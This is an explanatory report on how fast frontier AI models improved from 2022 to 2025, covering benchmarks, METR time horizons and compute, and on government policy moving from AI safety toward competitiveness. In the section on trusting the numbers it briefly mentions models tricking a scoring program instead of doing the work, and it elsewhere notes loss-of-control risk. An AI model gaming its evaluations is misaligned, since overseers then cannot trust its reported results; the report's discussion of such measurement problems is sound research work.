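# Frontier AI progress from 2022 to 2025 and the policy shift from safety to competitiveness

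## What do "frontier model", "AI safety" and "competitiveness" mean here?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability available at its release. Such models first reached a mass public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found that leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists. No system could do any of this reliably when ChatGPT launched.

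Government policy changed over the same years. In November 2023 ministers from the United States, China and some two dozen other countries met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that in June 2025 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that never used the word "safety". The omission suggests a retreat, but it can't show what the leaders had given up, because officials have used "safety" for several quite different aims. They have used "competitiveness" just as loosely. A government can drop one kind of safety and keep another, or gain one kind of competitiveness by giving up another, and the change is easy to miss when the label stays the same.

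### How developers make a frontier model

Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Engineers call each strength a weight, and weights make up most of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong.

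The first large stage of training is pre-training. Developers gather a huge amount of text, often with images and audio, mostly from the internet, and remove duplicates and some harmful material. With text, the network learns to predict the next word from the words before it. To do this well over billions or trillions of examples, it has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how arguments and computer programs work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model continues a text fluently but is not yet a good assistant.

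In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and penalises poor ones. Sometimes people judge the answers, which steers the model towards answers people prefer. Where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics or code, a program can check it instead.

The next stage is use, which engineers call inference. Customers seldom use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A system becomes an AI agent when developers also add software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work through many steps towards a goal.

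The usual measure of the effort behind a model is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy's summary of findings by Bengio and colleagues. A chip that did a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many, and 30,000 such chips running without pause would take between five and six weeks.

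Computing power at the time of use is a separate quantity, and it has come to matter more. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 from September 2024, is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns. A model without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a flawed line-by-line justification. A reasoning model listed several candidates, including a pencil and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on a coffee bean. Every intermediate step uses computing power each time someone asks a question, and some of these chains of thought wander or repeat themselves.

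Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. By late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Scores that high make it hard to tell leading models apart. If the questions were in the training data, the score also partly measures memory, and even without that problem, scores often overstate how well a system handles messy real work. Researchers have therefore tried to develop more reliable measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

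An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse or withdraw the service. Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody can recall open weights after release and that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily. The Trump administration argued for open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration said that start-ups can build on them without depending on a supplier, that firms with sensitive data need not send it to anyone, and that academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also said open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards.

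*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies "frontier" to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to specialised systems with capabilities that could cause harm. A general-purpose model can therefore lose the label when more advanced models appear, even if it hasn't changed. The European Union (EU) AI Act regulates a broader category, "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many kinds of task, whether or not they are at the frontier.

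### What "AI safety" covers

In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing serious harm from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Misuse occurs when someone who intends harm gets help from an AI system, for instance in writing malicious code, running a scam or working towards a biological weapon. In a malfunction, the system does something nobody intended, such as inventing a fact, giving poor medical advice or writing faulty code. If the system is an agent, people have less chance to step in before the damage spreads. Loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues reasonably class this as a kind of malfunction, although here the people who would normally correct the fault have lost the means to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

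The wide sense covers much more. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and included psychological, social and economic harms as well as physical ones. The UK's institute was the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, told a UK parliamentary committee that he considered unacceptable bias in an AI system a safety risk.

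The Bletchley governments distinguished between the two senses. They called fairness, privacy and reducing bias critically important, but used the phrase "particular safety risks" only for risks at the frontier, mainly misuse and problems of control. Bengio and colleagues have since narrowed their survey in a similar way. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies but still covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

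The wide sense of "AI safety" became a liability in American politics. Kraus reports that many Republicans suspect the phrase is a polite cover for progressive causes, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's attack on "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". The AI Action Plan accordingly told the federal standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Kraus accepts that the label sometimes includes these subjects, but worries that dislike of them may make officials suspicious of all talk of AI risk, including risks from weapons or accidents.

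Britain is a clearer example of one sense being dropped and the other kept. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always done, and that other parts of the department dealt with bias. Kraus calls the change backpedaling. The four evaluation priorities that officials set out in 2023 support Kraus, since one of them covered biased outputs, but Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time.

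The "security" in the new name is not a synonym for "safety", though officials often pair the words, as in President Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, listed in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. To an engineer, security means protecting an AI system from attackers who would damage it or steal its weights, and British officials defined it that way in 2023. To a defence ministry, it means protecting the country, including from people who attack with AI. A chatbot that gives a made-up drug dose is unsafe, though nobody has attacked anything. A thief who copies a model's weights has breached its security, even if no harm follows. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is a problem of both safety and national security.

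The renamed institute uses "security" in the defence ministry's sense, and its list of risks starts with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also remained concerned about loss of control. It warned in a ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

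Companies address AI safety in the narrow sense through their own frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capabilities in a company's models to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### Growth, leadership and independence

Competitiveness broadly means a country's ability to build, sell and use AI at least as well as its rivals, for economic or military advantage. Governments emphasize different parts of this.

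For some, competitiveness is mainly about economic growth. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote the best-known recent treatment at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Social Europe's *Draghi on 'competitiveness'* notes that he treats productivity as the main driver of living standards and rejects a zero-sum contest over trade surpluses. The same article asks why Draghi then kept a word that the economist Paul Krugman had called a "dangerous obsession". Krugman argued that countries are not rival firms, and that one can grow richer without making another poorer. In this sense of competitiveness, AI policy is largely about adoption, and it matters little who made the model. Britain's February 2025 agreement with the American AI company Anthropic, which aimed at better public services and faster growth, fits this sense.

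The White House has instead meant technological leadership over a rival state, above all China. President Trump's order of 23 January 2025, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (AGORA's copy), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order lists economic competitiveness as one purpose of that dominance. According to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits. This is the idea of an AI race, a contest between states or companies in which being first brings a decisive advantage. Only one country can be first, so a rival's progress counts as a loss even if everybody is better off. Calling AI development a race assumes that being first brings such an advantage, but whether it does is an empirical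 question.

Europe's governments have increasingly stressed independence from foreign suppliers. In *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi (2024) called for fewer dependencies and a narrower innovation gap with the United States and China. In June 2026 the European Commission made proposals on chips, cloud computing and AI (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The British defence think tank RUSI calls Europe's technology dependence a strategic liability in *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*.

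These aims can conflict. A European hospital that buys the best American model may become more productive but also deepen Europe's dependence on the US. The sale also advances one aim of the US government's plan, which is to export American AI to allies. A country that insists on domestic systems may have to accept worse ones, at least for some years.

Safety and competitiveness can also conflict. Testing takes time and staff, and a delay hurts more if a rival does not wait. Bengio and colleagues write that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. The Trump administration said that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal laws to replace them. American lawyers use the term preemption for federal action that overrides or blocks state law.

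But safety can also help a country compete. British ministers argued in 2023 that safer AI would lead to wider adoption. The Action Plan makes a similar argument. It says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It therefore recommends research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), control and robustness. It also lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk among the reasons sectors such as healthcare adopt AI slowly. So even a government that saw itself in a race treated some safety work as a way to win. Whether a safety rule helps or hurts competitiveness probably depends on the rule and on which kind of competitiveness a government wants.

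### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

Kraus covers most of the events up to July 2025. CounselStack gives the dates of the American orders, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the date of the Indian summit.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at the AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park.
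- May 2024: Governments meet at the AI Seoul Summit.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1; Draghi reports on European competitiveness.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Order 14110 and signs Order 14179; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1.
- February 2025: Paris hosts the AI Action Summit; Britain renames its AI Safety Institute.
- June 2025: G7 leaders issue their Statement on AI for Prosperity.
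- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- 16–20 February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- 3 June 2026: The European Commission proposes its Technological Sovereignty Package.
- December 2026: AI safety is again in dispute after a year of serious incidents.

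## How fast did frontier models improve from 2022 to 2025?

For a while, researchers could measure progress by giving every new model the same test. A team led from Berkeley published MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 86% for GPT-4. The Berkeley team had estimated that specialists would score about 90% in their own fields, and the leading models had passed that score by late 2025.

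Newer benchmarks started out harder but didn't stay hard for as long. Researchers at New York University published GPQA in November 2023, with science questions that people could not easily answer by searching the web. GPT-4 got 39%, and experts in the relevant subject got 65%. OpenAI's o1 reached 78% on a selected subset in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 92% on the same subset in November 2025. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source programs, and at first the best model fixed about 2%. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, when its GPT-4o could fix a third. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81%.

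Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that benchmarks saturate faster and faster, and that designers often pick questions because current models fail them. A benchmark also can't separate models when it is too hard for all of them. The models of 2022 would all have scored near zero on SWE-bench, and MMLU was saturated by late 2025. No single benchmark covers the whole period, so one curve for these years has to combine several.

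### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose models A and B take an easy test, and B and C take a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, and that makes A and C comparable. Epoch applies the same reasoning to well over a hundred models and many benchmarks at once. It uses item-response theory, a set of methods for comparing pupils who have sat different exams. The basic equation, from a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues called *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is:

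expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The abilities and difficulties aren't known beforehand, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the recorded scores.

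The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because only the differences between ability and difficulty matter. Multiplying both by the same positive number and dividing α by it would also leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore chooses two fixed points, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean "15% better" than 130.

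These are some of the models that held the top score when they came out:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
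| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |

The best score rose about 29 points in 33 months, but very little of that gain came early. In the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it rose by less than three points, and the intervals around the two scores overlap so much that the index is barely evidence of any improvement. It then rose about fourteen points in the next seven months, from GPT-4o to o1. In the spring of 2024, the best test scores gave some reason to think that progress was stalling.

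There is less evidence for 2022. In a separate analysis that includes older models with fewer test results, Epoch AI scores GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT, at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8. That would be a gain of about seven points in a year, but the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch advises caution about single estimates from before 2023.

### Did progress speed up?

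Epoch has tested for a speed-up in two ways. It found one both times, although the numbers differ.

In Epoch's analysis, the record score rose by about 8 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase that Epoch rounds to 90%. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but uses only the 17 that raised the record. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to those models' scores and tested 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope. The best fit was 8 April 2024.

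A bent line will nearly always fit 17 points slightly better than a straight one, so Epoch checked whether the improvement justified the extra complexity. The bent line scored better in about 90% of resampled datasets under one standard complexity penalty and about 80% under another, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The speed-up factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1, and the bend could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch did not test a continuously steepening curve, so the acceleration may have been gradual rather than sudden.

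In its other analysis, which uses data from September 2026, Epoch sorted the leading models by type instead of date. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since o1-mini and o1-preview appeared in September 2024. Other models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

Part of the difference comes from the years each analysis covers. The breakpoint analysis includes 2022, when scores rose quickly, and this raises its early rate to 8. The comparison by type starts with GPT-4, just before the flat year. The two methods also treat the arrival of reasoning models differently. On 12 September 2024, Epoch's line for reasoning models is already at 137.3, nearly five points above its line for other models. The comparison by type leaves this jump out of both slopes, while the breakpoint analysis includes it in the later slope because its lines must join.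 This might also be why the bend falls in April, five months before the first reasoning model came out, since a line that can't jump has to start rising earlier.

The trend for reasoning models has held up fairly well since. It predicted a record score of about 162 for June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. By mid-August, the trend predicted a record above 164, but no model in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5's score.

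### Measuring models in human working time

The ECI's weakness is that its points have no clear practical meaning. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has tried to solve this by measuring models in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task.

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues at METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, working only from examples, takes 56 minutes, and making a financial testing tool run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

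METR then timed skilled people doing the tasks. For most of the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years' experience, paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast, and recorded their screens to catch cheating. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

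The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's time horizon.

The success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, falls gradually as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at "around 50 minutes" in the paper's abstract and at 59 minutes in the body. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes. Going from 59 minutes to 15 halves the task length twice and raises the odds of success from even to four to one, so each halving roughly doubles the odds. By the same pattern, the model would have about a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

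The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to someone handing over work than an even chance on every task, provided they can learn which tasks belong in which group.

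Kwa and colleagues plotted models' horizons against their release dates. METR's original estimates were about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, 36 seconds for its stand-in for GPT-3.5, and five minutes for GPT-4. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the trend line, but the team could not easily distinguish this from noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the paper, puts o3's horizon at about 110 minutes.

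METR revised its test in January 2026. The new version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
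| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the revised tasks, the horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, from under four minutes to over five hours. The revision lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and raised the estimates for newer models, so recent growth looks steeper than before. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had no new measurements of models from before 2023 and had to reuse the old ones.

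Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Doubling every seven months means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year (2^(12/7)), while doubling every 3.6 months means a factor of about 10 (2^(12/3.6)). Starting from a one-hour model in early 2025, the slower rate would lead to an eleven-hour model by early 2027, and the faster rate to a hundred-hour model.

METR's latest figure is the faster of these. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two endpoints alone imply a doubling roughly every four months, but the small mismatch isn't worrying because the tasks changed in between.

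METR also assessed AI progress inside Anthropic that autumn. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

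### How far to trust the numbers

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is the best-known problem with public benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The ECI combines many tests, which limits the effect of any one leak but can't correct for widespread training on test questions. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and its staff review suspicious runs to see whether a model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Its results are therefore a useful check on the ECI, and they also show faster growth from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024.

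Human timing is a weaker part of METR's method. Long tasks are expensive to time because an engineer has to be paid for a day or more and may still fail. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the revised set that should take eight hours or more, and it estimated times for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks across the whole set lack valid timings.

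Errors in the human task times affect METR's time horizon estimates much more than the estimated doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would be more worrying because it could change the slope. This could happen if, for example, METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

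The intervals for single models are wide, and they widen as models approach the top of the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the test, which had few very long tasks left to distinguish strong models. Older benchmarks had the same problem, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR itself labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. In a research note of March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

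In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November came from a different set of tasks but is quite close to the original forecast.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem with using task length as the unit. METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results and found that it rises with the time humans take over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a half-hour task in the set is typically not much harder than a three-minute one. A model that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks,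 though both steps look the same on METR's chart.

This affects the period from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models, when leading horizons were mostly in that range. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, they got almost the same curve as METR's. The chart may therefore be a better guide to models' ability than to their time horizons in hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which they describe as entirely empirical.

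This result also helps explain why the ECI rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, even though both describe much the same progress. In METR's formula, a model's ability corresponds to the logarithm of its time horizon, so a steady yearly gain in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor each year.

### Tests and real work

All of these results come from tasks that a program can score. Most work can't be scored that way, and the tidiness of METR's tasks is probably a bigger limitation than any of the statistical problems.

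Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect by listing 16 features of messy work, such as a novel situation, a resource that can run out or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counting how many each of their longer tasks had. The tasks averaged 3.2 features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But models improved just as fast on the messier tasks. Among tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and tidier halves.

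METR's timings also come from people who are new to the code, which makes the horizons longer than they would be if insiders were timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a one-hour horizon corresponds to about 3 to 12 minutes of an insider's time.

That may help to explain a surprising result, also from METR. In July 2025 it published a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task, and developers who could use it mostly worked in a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

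The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on people who had the least to gain from them, so it doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. It does show that a model can do an hour-long test task half the time and still be no help to an expert, who has to explain the job, wait, and then check and repair the result. It also gives reason to be cautious about surveys, since even after finishing the work, the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

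METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. As a result, the results probably understated the benefit. METR thought it likely that AI was now speeding developers up, but considered its data weak evidence of how much.

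Models still lag on work that calls for judgment. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimization tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

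Despite all these objections, the evidence still shows that models improved enormously at work with checkable results between 2022 and 2025, and that they improved faster from some point in 2024. Two measures with different tasks and weaknesses show this, and no reanalysis has overturned it. The time horizon of any particular model is much less certain, and it is not an estimate of how much of someone's job the model can do.

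Whether the gap between tests and real work is reassuring depends on whether it is stable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, both at 80% success, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed at that size, real work would trail the tests by three years at the old rate of doubling, but by only a year and a half at the rate METR now reports. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but the evidence against a growing gap is also limited. Kwa and colleagues found that models improve as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, but their finding is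 older and none of their tasks was very messy.

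## What drove the progress, and why did the leaders' advantage shrink?

Between 2022 and 2025, developers improved models by using more computing power for training, finding methods that needed less of it for the same result, adding far more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and letting models work for longer before answering. Computing power has to be bought, but the other three relied mostly on know-how, which rivals could copy once they worked out what the leader had done, and this made a lead hard to keep.

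### The four inputs

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26, about 24 times as many. But new records did not always take more compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4's score a month later, and Epoch estimates that it took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, about three times as many as GPT-4. Most developers keep these figures secret, and Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

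Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers can reach the same level of ability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes one well-known gain that came from correcting a mistake. Until 2022, developers built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of their earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Training Chinchilla took about the same compute, and it did better on nearly all their tests.

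The effect of post-training is easiest to see where pre-training barely changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149.

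When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed that extra computation while answering can improve a model's results. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The gain from 74% to 93% needed no further training, but it needed up to a thousand times as much computation per question. The jump from 12% to 74% is harder to attribute to either training or computation while answering, because reinforcement learning taught o1 to make good use of a long chain of thought.

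### How the inputs combine

In the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Ho and colleagues also used a simple equation to separate training compute from everything else:

ability = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the training compute, k describes how much extra compute helps, and b covers everything else that makes a model better. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the small and large models in each family with the same recipe, so differences in ability within a family should come from compute alone.

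Their central value for k converts to about 4 points on the ECI's scale. Doubling the training compute therefore adds about 2.8 points (4 × ln 2), whether the model is small or large.

GPT-5 scored 23.8 points more than GPT-4. If Epoch's compute estimates are right, GPT-5 had 3.1 times the training compute, which accounts for about 4.6 points. The remaining 19.2 must come from other inputs, which together had the same effect as a further 120-fold increase in compute, approximately (e^(19.2/4)). Since the factors multiply, better pre-training could have contributed a factor of 10, reinforcement learning 4 and longer thinking 3. Factors of 4, 5 and 6 would fit just as well, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which split is right.

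### Was it mostly algorithms?

For frontier models as a group, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year. This "algorithmic" progress accounts for a little over half of the yearly growth in ability, and the rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. "Algorithmic" here includes better data, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, because the estimate combines them all.

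The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The team's range is from no gain to fiftyfold, and algorithms could account for anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths of progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families imply efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the team could not explain the difference.

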